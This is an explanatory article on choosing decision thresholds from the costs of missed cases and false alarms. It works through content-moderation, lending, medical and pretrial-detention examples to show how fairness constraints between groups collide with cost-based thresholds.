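# Decision thresholds for different groups when missed cases and false alarms carry different costs

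## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A decision threshold is the level of estimated risk at which a decision maker acts on a case. Courts use thresholds in deciding which defendants to hold before trial, banks in refusing loans, doctors in ordering treatment, and online platforms in deleting posts. A statistical model gives each case a score, and a fixed rule turns the score into a yes or a no. Since the score is only an estimate, the rule will miss some cases that needed action and flag others that did not. These two mistakes rarely do equal harm. Unnecessary chemotherapy is miserable, but most people would risk it to avoid leaving a cancer untreated, which can kill them.

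The right threshold depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of a false alarm. Choosing one is harder when the cases come from different groups, such as men and women, or speakers of different languages. A single threshold applies the same rule to everyone, but it usually produces more missed cases in one group and more false alarms in the other. Separate thresholds can even out the errors, but they mean treating some people with the same risk differently.

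### One system and its four outcomes

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a system that removes bullying from a social network. Human labellers read a sample of posts and mark the ones that break the platform's rule against bullying and harassment. A machine-learning model trains on those labels and then gives every new post a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts that look more like bullying. The platform chooses a cutoff, and the system deletes any post that scores at or above it, without human review, and leaves the others up. The system will make mistakes, because bullying is hard for an outsider to recognise. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, bullying can be harder to detect automatically than other violations because it is highly personal, so the company also relies on users to report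 it.

A post that really is bullying is a positive case, where "positive" means only that the condition is present. Deleting such a post is a true positive, and leaving it up is a false negative. Deleting a harmless post is a false positive, and leaving it up is a true negative.

False positives can be conspicuous. On 17 October 2026 the coalition behind No Kings, a US protest movement, lost its Instagram account for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems for this and for other restrictions on political accounts that autumn. A false negative, such as an abusive post that stays up, seldom makes the news, though the person it attacks will notice it.

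Suppose the system scores 1,000 posts that users have reported, all by authors from group A, and the cutoff is 0.5. The table below shows invented counts. It is called a confusion table, and it has decisions in the rows and the truth in the columns.

| Group A | Bullying | Not bullying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 300 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 400 |
| Left up | 100 (false negatives) | 500 (true negatives) | 600 |
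| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group's cases that are positive, 400 of 1,000, or 40%. (Among all posts, reported or not, it would be far lower.) The false negative rate is the share of positive cases that the system misses, 100 of 400, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it wrongly acts on, 100 of 600, or about 17%. Precision is the share of removals that were right, 300 of 400, or 75%.

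The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The same 100 wrongful removals are 17% of the harmless posts, 25% of the removals and 10% of all posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was a mistake, and mistaken removals were fewer than one in a thousand of all pieces of content. Both figures count the same errors, but the first is one minus precision, while the second divides by everything users posted, nearly all of it harmless, and so is close to a false positive rate. By the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision across all policy areas averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. None of these figures measures false negatives, so a platform could reach very high precision by removing only the most blatant posts and missing the rest.

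### Two groups under one threshold

Comparing groups fairly requires knowing what a score means in each. A score is calibrated when it equals the fraction of cases with that score that are positive, so that 60% of posts scoring 0.6 are bullying. Scores can be calibrated overall but not within each group. If 70 of 100 posts scoring 0.6 from one group are bullying, and 50 of 100 from another, the average is still 60%, but the score is too low for the first group and too high for the second. A cutoff of 0.6 then no longer equals the probability of bullying among each group's posts exactly at the cutoff. Bakalar and colleagues call that probability the implied threshold.

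The next table adds 1,000 reported posts from a second group, B, which has a lower base rate of 25%. The score takes four values and is calibrated within both groups, so at each score the same fraction of posts is bullying in A as in B.

| Score | Posts, group A | Of these, bullying | Posts, group B | Of these, bullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 700 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
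| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 250 |

Moving the cutoff trades one error for the other. If the platform lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2, group A's missed bullying falls from 100 posts to 40, while its wrongful removals rise from 100 to 240. The ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a wrongful removal determines whether that change is worthwhile and which threshold is best. Only a better score can reduce both errors at once. Meta says it has found one. It reports that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of its review requests. According to company figures cited by Wallace, the models make 13% fewer errors than the reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

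Now hold the cutoff at 0.5 for both groups.

| At cutoff 0.5 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts removed | 40% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 25% (100 of 400) | 40% (100 of 250) |
| False positive rate | 17% (100 of 600) | 7% (50 of 750) |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |

The system treats any two posts with the same score identically, and the scores are equally well calibrated for both groups. But it removes harmless posts from group A two and a half times as often as harmless posts from group B, and it is more likely to miss bullying from group B. This happens because a larger share of group A's posts have high scores, so a larger share of both its bullying posts and its harmless posts clear the cutoff. The system misses 100 bullying posts in each group, but the miss rate is higher for group B because it has fewer bullying posts in total.

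Changing the common cutoff does not close the gap. At 0.2 the false negative rates are 10% and 28%, and at 0.7 they are 55% and 64%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a larger simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups, with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score calibrated by construction. Again, no threshold closed the gap in error rates. Bakalar and colleagues note that one can construct score distributions in which the group with the higher base rate does not end up with more false positives and fewer misses, but these tend to have several peaks, and the Facebook team had not seen such distributions in practice.

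Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, treat such gaps as an expected consequence of accurate scoring when groups have different distributions of risk. An error rate averages over every case in a group, including those far from the cutoff, so it can differ between groups even when the same standard applies at the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality, and it also affects precision. Precision was equal above only because, in both groups, half the removed posts happen to score 0.6 and half 0.9.

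### Parity constraints and why they collide

Many researchers nonetheless regard a gap of this kind as an unfairness to correct. A parity constraint is a requirement that some rate be equal across groups. Five of them recur in the literature:

- Demographic parity requires the system to act on the same share of each group.
- Equal false negative rates require it to miss the same share of each group's positive cases.
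- Equal false positive rates require it to act wrongly on the same share of each group's negative cases.
- Equalised odds requires both error rates to be equal at once.
- Equal precision requires that, of the cases on which the system acts, the same share be positive in each group.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the term "equalised odds". It also uses "equal opportunity" for a weaker rule that equalises the true positive rate, and therefore the false negative rate, but not the false positive rate. In that paper the positive case is usually the welcome one, such as a borrower who will repay. In moderation or pretrial detention the positive case is the unwelcome one, so readers need to check which outcome an author calls positive before comparing results.

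In the example only equal precision holds. No adjustment could bring all five about, because the rates are tied together arithmetically. Write *b* for the base rate. Then

false positive rate = (1 − false negative rate) × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision.

The first factor is the share of bullying posts that the system catches, the second is the number of bullying posts per harmless post, and the third is the number of wrongful removals per correct one. Their product is the false positive rate, which is 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.33, or 17%, for group A and 0.60 × 0.33 × 0.33, or 7%, for group B. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives or catches nothing. Corbett-Davies and Goel credit this result to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova.

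A parallel theorem concerns scores. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, calibration within each group and equal error rates generally cannot both hold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved an exact version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, using average scores instead of error rates. They showed that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal: scores are calibrated within each group, positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do negative cases. Even satisfying all three approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. In the example, bullying posts average 0.64 in group A and 0.53 in group B, while harmless posts average 0.24 and 0.16.

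As *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out, the theorem restricts only a single output, and a score and the decisions based on it are two separate outputs. A platform can therefore keep a calibrated score and still aim for equal error rates in its decisions by giving each group its own cutoff. If group A's cutoff stays at 0.5 and group B's drops to 0.2, the false negative rates become 25% for group A and 28% for group B, and the false positive rates become 17% and 16%. This nearly equalises the odds without changing the scores. But precision in group B drops to 60%, and a post with a 30% chance of being bullying now stays up if its author belongs to group A and comes down if the author belongs to group B.

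### How the dispute developed

The practice of calculating thresholds from costs is older than the argument about groups. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) showed how the costs of each outcome determine the probability at which to act, and why it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. A bank, for example, may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan did not consider groups, which became prominent in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Its developers replied that its predictive values were equal across race, so each side was citing a different parity constraint. The same year, Hardt and colleagues showed how to equalise the error rates of an existing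 score by setting a threshold for each group, sometimes with an element of chance. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) replied in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that a single threshold does most for public safety, net of the costs of detention, and that the parity rules they studied give up some of that benefit because they generally require different thresholds by race. The Facebook paper of 2021 applied the cost-based approach to content moderation. It bases thresholds on what each error costs the people in each group, so thresholds differ between groups only when those costs do.

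Sixteen people wrote that paper, all listing Facebook (now Meta) as their affiliation. Two had already taken part in the dispute, Sam Corbett-Davies as lead author of the 2017 reply and Manish Raghavan as one of the three who proved the theorem about calibrated scores. The paper presents one team's approach "within the context of a large technology company". The groups in its bullying example and the patients in its medical example are hypothetical. When Facebook (2021) announced the paper, it said its Responsible AI team had relied on "these and other approaches" for an initial set of systems, but did not name the systems.

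## How a cost matrix fixes the threshold

A cost matrix has the same four cells as a confusion table, but each cell holds the cost of one outcome rather than a count of cases.

| | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C(TP), true positive | C(FP), false positive |
| Do not act | C(FN), false negative | C(TN), true negative |

The costs need not be in money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness, and a benefit can count as a negative cost. The only requirement is that in each column the wrong decision costs more than the right one. If acting on a negative case did no harm, the best policy would be to act on everybody, regardless of score.

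### The rule for a single case

Suppose a case has probability *p* of being positive. Acting on it costs, on average, *p* × C(TP) + (1 − *p*) × C(FP). Leaving it alone costs *p* × C(FN) + (1 − *p*) × C(TN). The decision maker should act when the first sum is no higher than the second, which rearranges to

(1 − *p*) × [C(FP) − C(TN)] ≤ *p* × [C(FN) − C(TP)].

Each bracket is the extra cost of getting one kind of case wrong. Write *F* for the first, the extra cost of a false alarm, and *M* for the second, the extra cost of a miss. Solving for *p* gives Elkan's general threshold:

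act when *p* ≥ *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Dividing top and bottom by *F* gives 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* = *M*/*F* is the cost ratio. A ratio of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a ratio of 4 at 20% and a ratio of 9 at 10%. If right decisions cost nothing, *c* is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses that version for fair classification and notes that scaling both costs by the same factor leaves every decision unchanged. Adding the same amount to both cells of a column also changes nothing, since the decision maker incurs it either way. The four costs in the matrix therefore affect the threshold only through the ratio of the two differences, *M* and *F*.

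The threshold will be wrong if *M* and *F* are not calculated as differences. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth, but gives 1% of those who take it a side effect as bad as a heart attack. Someone who assumed that correct decisions cost nothing would weigh a heart attack against a 1% chance of something equally bad, get a cost ratio of 100, and treat anyone with a risk above about 1%. But the drug prevents a heart attack in only one in ten of the patients who would otherwise have one, and exposes all of them to the risk of the side effect. The extra cost of a miss is therefore 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 heart attacks, the ratio is 9, and the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

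### Lending and spam

A bank might earn 1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays, lose 9,000 on a default, and neither gain nor lose by refusing. It should then lend when *p* × 1,000 is at least (1 − *p*) × 9,000, where *p* is now the probability of repayment, which means lending when *p* is at least 90%. If the bank lends to a hundred applicants who each have a 95% chance of repaying, it earns 95,000 and loses 45,000 on average. If they each have an 85% chance, it earns 85,000 and loses 135,000, although most of them would repay.

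To express this as a cost ratio, treat refusal as the intervention and a future default as the positive case:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Lend | 9,000 | −1,000 |

A miss, lending to someone who defaults, costs the bank 9,000 more than refusing the loan. A false alarm, refusing someone who would have repaid, has an extra cost of 0 − (−1,000) = 1,000, the profit the bank gives up. The cost ratio is therefore 9, and the bank should refuse when the probability of default reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If lending were the intervention and repayment the positive case, the ratio would be 1/9, and the bank should lend when the probability of repayment reaches 90%. The decisions are the same either way, but a cost ratio is hard to interpret unless its author states which action and outcome it refers to.

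Both "refuse" cells in this matrix should hold the same number, because refusing a loan leaves the bank in the same position whoever the applicant was. Many people would instead enter zeros for both right decisions, 9,000 for a default and 1,000 for turning away a good customer. Elkan objects for this reason to a similar matrix that accompanies the German credit dataset, a standard collection of loan records, with 5 for lending to a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. The mistake doesn't change the threshold, because it only adds a constant to one column, but it does distort totals. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer in each of the four cells with a bank that has four good borrowers. The second bank is better off by 8, but the faulty matrix gives a difference of 6, because the two banks have different numbers of good customers.

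Another mistake is to read the cost ratio as a probability. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, an official worked example for the widely used software library scikit-learn, has a code comment that gives the threshold for the same 5-to-1 matrix as 1/5. Elkan's rule gives 1/6, because the *odds* at the threshold are 1 to 5, which is a probability of 1/6.

In spam filtering, unlike in medicine, false alarms cost more than missed cases. Bakalar and colleagues suppose that a platform regards wrongly removing a post as ten times as bad as leaving a spam post up. Then *c* = 0.1 and the threshold is 1/1.1, or 0.91. A post that is 90% likely to be spam stays up, because removing a hundred such posts would take down ten legitimate ones, at a cost of 100, while leaving them all up would leave 90 spam posts, at a cost of 90. Wrong removals hurt authors and spam hurts readers,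 so authors alone would want almost nothing filtered and readers would want much more. The figure of ten therefore expresses the platform's priorities and is not something it could measure.

### The same threshold from the total cost

Bakalar and colleagues reach the short form by another route, which starts from all the cases at once. With false positives as the unit of account, the total cost of a cutoff *t* is

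cost(*t*) = FP(*t*) + *c* × FN(*t*).

Now raise the cutoff very slightly. Some small number of cases, *n*, had scores right at the old cutoff, and the system no longer acts on them. Say a fraction *q* of them are positive. False positives fall by *n*(1 − *q*) and false negatives rise by *nq*, so the total cost changes by

−*n*(1 − *q*) + *c* × *nq*.

At the best cutoff, a small move in either direction gains nothing, so this change is zero. Then *cq* = 1 − *q*, and the implied threshold is *q* = 1/(1 + *c*).

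In the paper's calculus, *n* appears as the density of scores at the cutoff, and it cancels because it multiplies both terms. When more cases are at the cutoff, moving it helps more people and harms more people in the same proportion, so the density doesn't affect whether the total gain exceeds the total loss. The base rate drops out too, because the calculation uses only cases at the cutoff.

For the two groups in the bullying example, if missing a bullying post is three times as bad as wrongly removing a post, the threshold is 25%.

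| Total cost at *c* = 3 | Group A (base rate 40%) | Group B (base rate 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | 600 | 750 |
| Cutoff 0.2 | 240 + 3 × 40 = 360 | 120 + 3 × 70 = 330 |
| Cutoff 0.5 | 100 + 3 × 100 = 400 | 50 + 3 × 100 = 350 |
| Cutoff 0.7 | 20 + 3 × 220 = 680 | 10 + 3 × 160 = 490 |

The same cutoff is cheapest in both groups, despite their different base rates and very different spreads of scores. (No post scores between 0.1 and 0.3, so 0.2 and 0.25 produce identical decisions.)

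### Three conditions

The derivation works only if the score rises with risk. If bullying were most common among posts with mid-range scores, no single cutoff could separate those posts from the rest, and the point where the cost stops changing might not minimize it.

It also requires the decisions to be independent, meaning that acting on one case doesn't limit the options for any other. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with intensive care, where a hospital has a fixed number of beds. The cutoff is then the score at which the beds run out, which depends on the number of very sick patients and the spread of their scores.

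Finally, the costs have to be the same from case to case. Elkan's counterexample is card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. In the scikit-learn example, which uses invented values, refusing a fraud gains €50, refusing a legitimate payment loses €5, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its amount, and approving a fraud loses all of it. For a payment of *x* euros, the general formula then gives a threshold of (5 + 0.02*x*)/(55 + 1.02*x*), which is 8% for a €10 purchase, 4.5% for €100 and 2.3% for €1,000. The example instead uses a single tuned cutoff of 0.03 for all payments. On a test set of about 142,000 transactions, this earns €249,433, compared with €244,920 for a cutoff of 0.5 and €221,445 for approving everything. With accurate probabilities, a threshold that varied with the amount should earn more.

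### Weights that are not costs

Software for training models often lets the user give one class more weight, and the user can apply the cost ratio there. Elkan showed that a classifier that cuts at 0.5 will behave like one that cuts at *t* if the user multiplies the number of negative training examples, or their weight, by *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1/*c*. With a cost ratio of 3, that means keeping a third of the negative examples. A post with a 25% chance of being bullying then gets a score of 50%, so the cutoff of 0.5 falls in the right place, but the score is no longer the post's probability of being bullying.

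Elkan argued that rebalancing the training data does little for the standard learning methods of the time, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) gives another reason to follow this advice. It re-ran a range of published clinical prediction tasks and found that rebalancing often made the predicted probabilities worse, and that moving the threshold on a calibrated model could deliver many of the benefits credited to rebalancing. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the distortion was largest where one class was rarest, which is where people are most inclined to rebalance. It also found that one recalibration step on held-out data restored the probabilities to about their original quality.

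Using both methods together counts the costs twice. Weighting by *c* in training multiplies the odds of a positive case by *c*, and the threshold 1/(1 + *c*) then applies the ratio again, so the system behaves as if the ratio were *c*². With *c* = 3, it flags cases once their true probability reaches 10% instead of 25%. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a model to detect opioid misuse with a false negative costing three times as much as a false positive, then chose the cutoff with the highest F1 score, an average of precision and the true positive rate. F1 doesn't include the cost ratio, so the cutoff may not match the 3 to 1 ratio used in training. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 performance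 measures and found that only F1 both fails to reward correct probabilities and lacks a clear focus on either statistical performance or the costs of errors.

Weights on error *rates* cause a subtler problem. Suppose a platform minimises the false positive rate plus *w* times the false negative rate. In a group of *N* cases with base rate *b*, one more false positive adds 1/[*N*(1 − *b*)] to the total, and one more false negative adds *w*/(*Nb*). Dividing the second by the first gives the cost ratio that the platform is really using:

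*c* = *w*(1 − *b*)/*b*, so the threshold is *b*/[*b* + *w*(1 − *b*)].

With equal weights (*w* = 1), the threshold equals the base rate, which is 40% for group A and 25% for group B. A missed bullying post therefore counts as much as 1.5 wrongful removals in group A and three in group B, although nobody chose these ratios.

Medical researchers set a cost ratio whenever they pick the cutoff that maximises Youden's index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the index treats the two errors equally only when half the population is ill, despite its reputation for always doing so and for ignoring how common the disease is. If a quarter are ill, one missed patient weighs as much as three false alarms, and if three quarters are ill, one false alarm weighs as much as three missed patients. Smits doubts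 that an oncologist would care less about missing lung cancer in men than in women because the disease is more common in men. He accepts that the index can suit a health service that wants a sensitive test for screening and a specific one before surgery, and objects only to using it by default.

When costs are fixed, the base rate does not change the probability threshold, but it does change the matching cutoff on a raw test result. In Smits's example of a fictitious test, with equal costs fixed in advance, the best cutoff is stricter at a prevalence of 25% than at 75%. The same test result means a lower chance of disease where the disease is rarer, so the cutoff must be stricter there to keep the probability threshold the same.

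Plain accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, avoids this problem because it counts errors, but it fixes the cost ratio at 1 and the threshold at 50%. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, a general machine-learning conference and FAccT, which specialises in fairness. They point out that using accuracy for criminal sentencing treats imprisoning an innocent person as equal to releasing a guilty one.

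### Net benefit and decision curves

The cost matrix also gives a way to measure how much good a model does at its threshold. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, set out the algebra. Compare the model with a policy of never acting. Each true positive saves *M* and each false positive costs an extra *F*, so the total gain is *M* × TP − *F* × FP. Divide by *M* and by the number of cases, *N*. Since *F*/*M* is 1/*c*, which equals *t*/(1 − *t*), the result is

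net benefit = TP/*N* − [*t*/(1 − *t*)] × FP/*N*.

Its unit is true positives per case. For group A at a threshold of 25%, the system removes 360 bullying posts and 240 harmless ones, so the net benefit is 0.36 − 0.24/3 = 0.28. That is worth as much as removing 28 bullying posts in every 100 posts and nothing else. (Because the formula divides by *M*, adding up net benefits from groups with different values of *M* can mislead.)

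Often nobody can say exactly how much worse one error is than the other. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way round this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which is to calculate the net benefit at every threshold that a reasonable person might choose and plot the results as a curve. The usual comparisons are acting on everyone and acting on no one. These are some points on the curve for group A, with the score cutoff set equal to the threshold:

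| Threshold | Cost ratio | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of removing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.10 | −2.00 |

Removing nothing scores 0 at every threshold. At a threshold of 5% the model is useless, because even the safest-looking posts have a 10% chance of being bullying, so the platform would remove every post anyway. At thresholds from 25% to 80%, the model beats both removing everything and removing nothing. People who disagree about the cost ratio within that range can therefore agree that the model is worth using, though they cannot yet agree on which posts to remove.

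In a hypothetical curve for prostate biopsies from Vickers and colleagues, using the model is better than a biopsy for every man unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. A threshold that low would mean accepting more than thirty unnecessary biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, which they consider hard to justify for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis. They stop the curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. The plausible range can be much wider. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help decide between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is a threshold of 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. But clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, or cost ratios from 19 down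 to 1.5.

A decision curve can be used to compare models at the same threshold, but not to compare net benefits at different thresholds. The model's net benefit for group A falls from 0.28 to 0.20 between 25% and 50%, but this does not mean the platform is better off at 25%. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain that the formula fixes the value of a true positive at 1 and varies the cost of a false positive with the threshold, an assumption that may be wrong. This does not matter if one model is best over the whole plausible range. If two curves cross, someone has to decide how much weight to give each part of the range. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the cost of errors over only the plausible thresholds, say 5% to 20%, on a scale that keeps the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative fixed.

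## Equal and unequal costs between groups

Since the threshold depends only on the cost ratio, Bakalar and colleagues give two groups different thresholds only if their ratios differ. Their method has three steps:

1. List the costs and benefits that the system may produce for people in each group, and how these trade off against one another.
2. Choose openly which costs and benefits to put first, and for whom.
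3. Check that the system achieves the chosen trade-off in practice.

Statistics can settle only whether a system makes the intended trade-off between errors, so the paper sorts questions of fairness into three levels. Product questions are about what the system is for and how it should balance the interests of the people it affects. Policy questions are about the rules, such as whether a ban on bullying covers the kinds of abuse that a particular minority suffers. Implementation questions are about whether labellers and models apply the rules correctly and make the intended trade-off in every group. The trade-off is chosen at the product and policy levels, and engineers then test the implementation against it. If a model passes and people still have good reason to think the system unfair, the company knows to look at the rules or the purpose of the product.

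Companies sometimes announce such a choice. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that its filters would require "much higher confidence" before taking down content, and that the tradeoff was catching "less bad stuff". Meta was in effect lowering *c*. He didn't give a figure for the ratio, which an engineer would need to check the system.

Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe a similar division of labour in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*. (Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela had also worked on the Facebook paper.) They hold that AI practitioners should not have to make important fairness trade-offs, because nobody can expect them to know enough about how people use the product. LinkedIn's models must give equally qualified members similar scores, and any effort to improve a group's outcomes happens in the surrounding product, such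 as a prompt telling recruiters that their search has found few women. Under the Facebook method, by contrast, deciding that an error is more serious in one group changes the threshold itself.

### The chemotherapy example

Bakalar and colleagues illustrate the method with a doctor who must decide which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor can sort patients into four risk categories but cannot tell which patients within a category have cancer. After consulting experts and others with a stake in the decision, the doctor judges that an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. Bakalar and colleagues assume that this ratio applies to every patient, although real patients would have a say in their own treatment.

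| Risk of cancer | Women with / without cancer | Cost if treated / untreated | Men with / without cancer | Cost if treated / untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 1 / 9 | 9 / 4 |
| 17% | 1 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 10 | 10 / 8 |
| 25% | 2 / 6 | 6 / 8 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| 50% | 5 / 5 | 5 / 20 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 12 |

Treating the eight women in the 25% category means six unnecessary courses of chemotherapy, at a cost of 6. Leaving them untreated means two missed cancers, at a cost of 8, so the doctor should treat them. For both sexes, the same comparison in each row shows that the doctor should treat patients in the two riskiest categories and nobody else. This agrees with the formula, which puts the threshold at 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The cancer is more common among the women (9 of 34, or 26%) than among the men (7 of 32, or 22%), but this difference does not affect the threshold.

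The error rates differ between the sexes. The doctor misses two of the nine cancers in women, a false negative rate of 22%, and three of the seven in men, a rate of 43%. The false positive rate is higher in women, with 11 of 25 healthy women receiving chemotherapy compared with 6 of 25 healthy men. The doctor leaves men in the 17% category untreated because treating them would catch two more cancers but give chemotherapy to ten healthy men, and the doctor has already judged ten unnecessary treatments to be worse than two missed cancers. The higher false negative rate in men is therefore not evidence of neglect, and equalising the rates would make at least one sex worse off by the doctor's own standard.

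Now suppose that the cancer is more aggressive in women, so that a missed case is more likely to kill. Bakalar and colleagues give no figure, so assume the ratio rises to 6 for women and stays at 4 for men. The women's threshold falls to 1/7, or about 14%, and the doctor now treats the six women in the 17% category as well. Only one of the nine cancers in women goes untreated, so their false negative rate falls to 11%. The men's rate is still 43%, so the gap between the sexes widens from 21 percentage points to 32. Five more healthy women are treated, which raises the women's false positive rate from 44% to 64%. A rise in the ratio from 4 to 4.9 would not have changed any treatment decisions, because the 17% category has five healthy women for each one with cancer.

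A more aggressive cancer does not always call for a lower threshold, because the threshold depends on how much harm treatment prevents. Suppose a cancer kills 80% of women without treatment and 70% with it, but 40% of men without treatment and 10% with it. Missing 100 cases in each group then leads to 10 more deaths among women and 30 more among men. If chemotherapy is equally unpleasant for both sexes, women should have the higher threshold, although the cancer is deadlier for them.

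### The equal-threshold principle

Written out in full, the argument for equal thresholds has four premises:

- A false positive is equally bad in both groups.
- A false negative is equally bad in both groups.
- A given score means the same probability of a positive case in both groups.
- The aim is to minimise total cost, whoever bears it.

The system should therefore apply the same implied threshold to both groups, which it can do with a single score cutoff. Bakalar and colleagues state the two premises about costs and call the result the key fairness principle behind their analyses.

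Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, sketch the proof for a decision maker such as a bank. The bank's total loss is the sum of its losses on each group, and a group's cutoff affects only that group's loss, so the bank can choose each cutoff separately. For every group, the best cutoff is the score at which the probability of repayment reaches the same break-even point. The bank therefore arrives at equal thresholds by minimizing its loss on each group, without having to impose them as a constraint.

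The proof that the implied thresholds are equal does not require scores to mean the same thing in both groups, though that premise is needed to conclude that the score cutoffs are equal too. If 90% of applicants with a credit score of 600 repaid in one group and only 85% did in the other, a bank with a break-even point of 90% would lend at 600 in the first group and require a higher score in the second. The implied threshold would still be 90% in both.

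The premises about costs are stronger than the conclusion requires, since doubling both costs in one group would leave its threshold unchanged. The absolute size of the harm would matter if, say, the platform had a limited number of human reviewers to divide between the groups. The aim of minimising total cost ignores how the costs are shared, and people who care about that may reject it.

### Cases where costs may differ

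In medicine, it can be much safer to assume that missed cases are equally costly for all groups than to assume the same of false alarms. Flores and colleagues discuss screening for prostate cancer, where a missed case may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They find it natural to count a death as equally costly for every patient. It is less obvious that erectile dysfunction would trouble a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old equally, so a doctor who values all lives equally might still use different thresholds for them.

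In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that costs differ by race in American policing and detention. Huq also co-wrote the 2017 paper that favoured a single threshold for pretrial detention. He judges a policy by whether it harms a disadvantaged racial group more than it benefits that group. He concludes that, for less serious crimes, the state should require a higher risk before detaining a black suspect than before detaining a white one.

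The argument rests on harm to people other than the suspect. One in four black children has had a parent in prison or jail, and research that Huq cites links parental incarceration to a 49% increase in infant mortality among black families, with no comparable increase among white families. Heavy policing also leads employers and others to see black men as likely criminals, even those who have never had contact with the police. Because American neighbourhoods remain segregated, these harms fall mostly on other black people. Most crime takes place within racial groups, so the benefit of preventing it goes largely to the same community. If detention harms black communities more than white ones and the benefit is no larger, the break-even risk must be higher for black suspects.

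In a simplified cost matrix from Corbett-Davies and Goel, detention has the same cost whether or not the defendant would have offended, and it has a benefit only if it prevents a crime. The threshold is then the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing the crime. If preventing the crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50%. If spillovers add 40% to the cost of detaining black defendants, their threshold rises to 70%. Because a family suffers whether or not the detained person was dangerous, the spillovers make a false positive worse and also reduce the advantage of a correct detention over a miss.

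Huq recommends a single threshold for serious violent crime, arguing that spillovers are negligible compared with the harm of a murder or an armed robbery. The arithmetic only partly supports this. If preventing the crime is worth twenty times the cost of detention, the thresholds in the example become 5% and 7%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, but the threshold for black defendants is still 40% higher than the one for white defendants. Serious violence is rare, so many defendants could have a predicted risk between 5% and 7%, and the choice of threshold would determine whether they are released.

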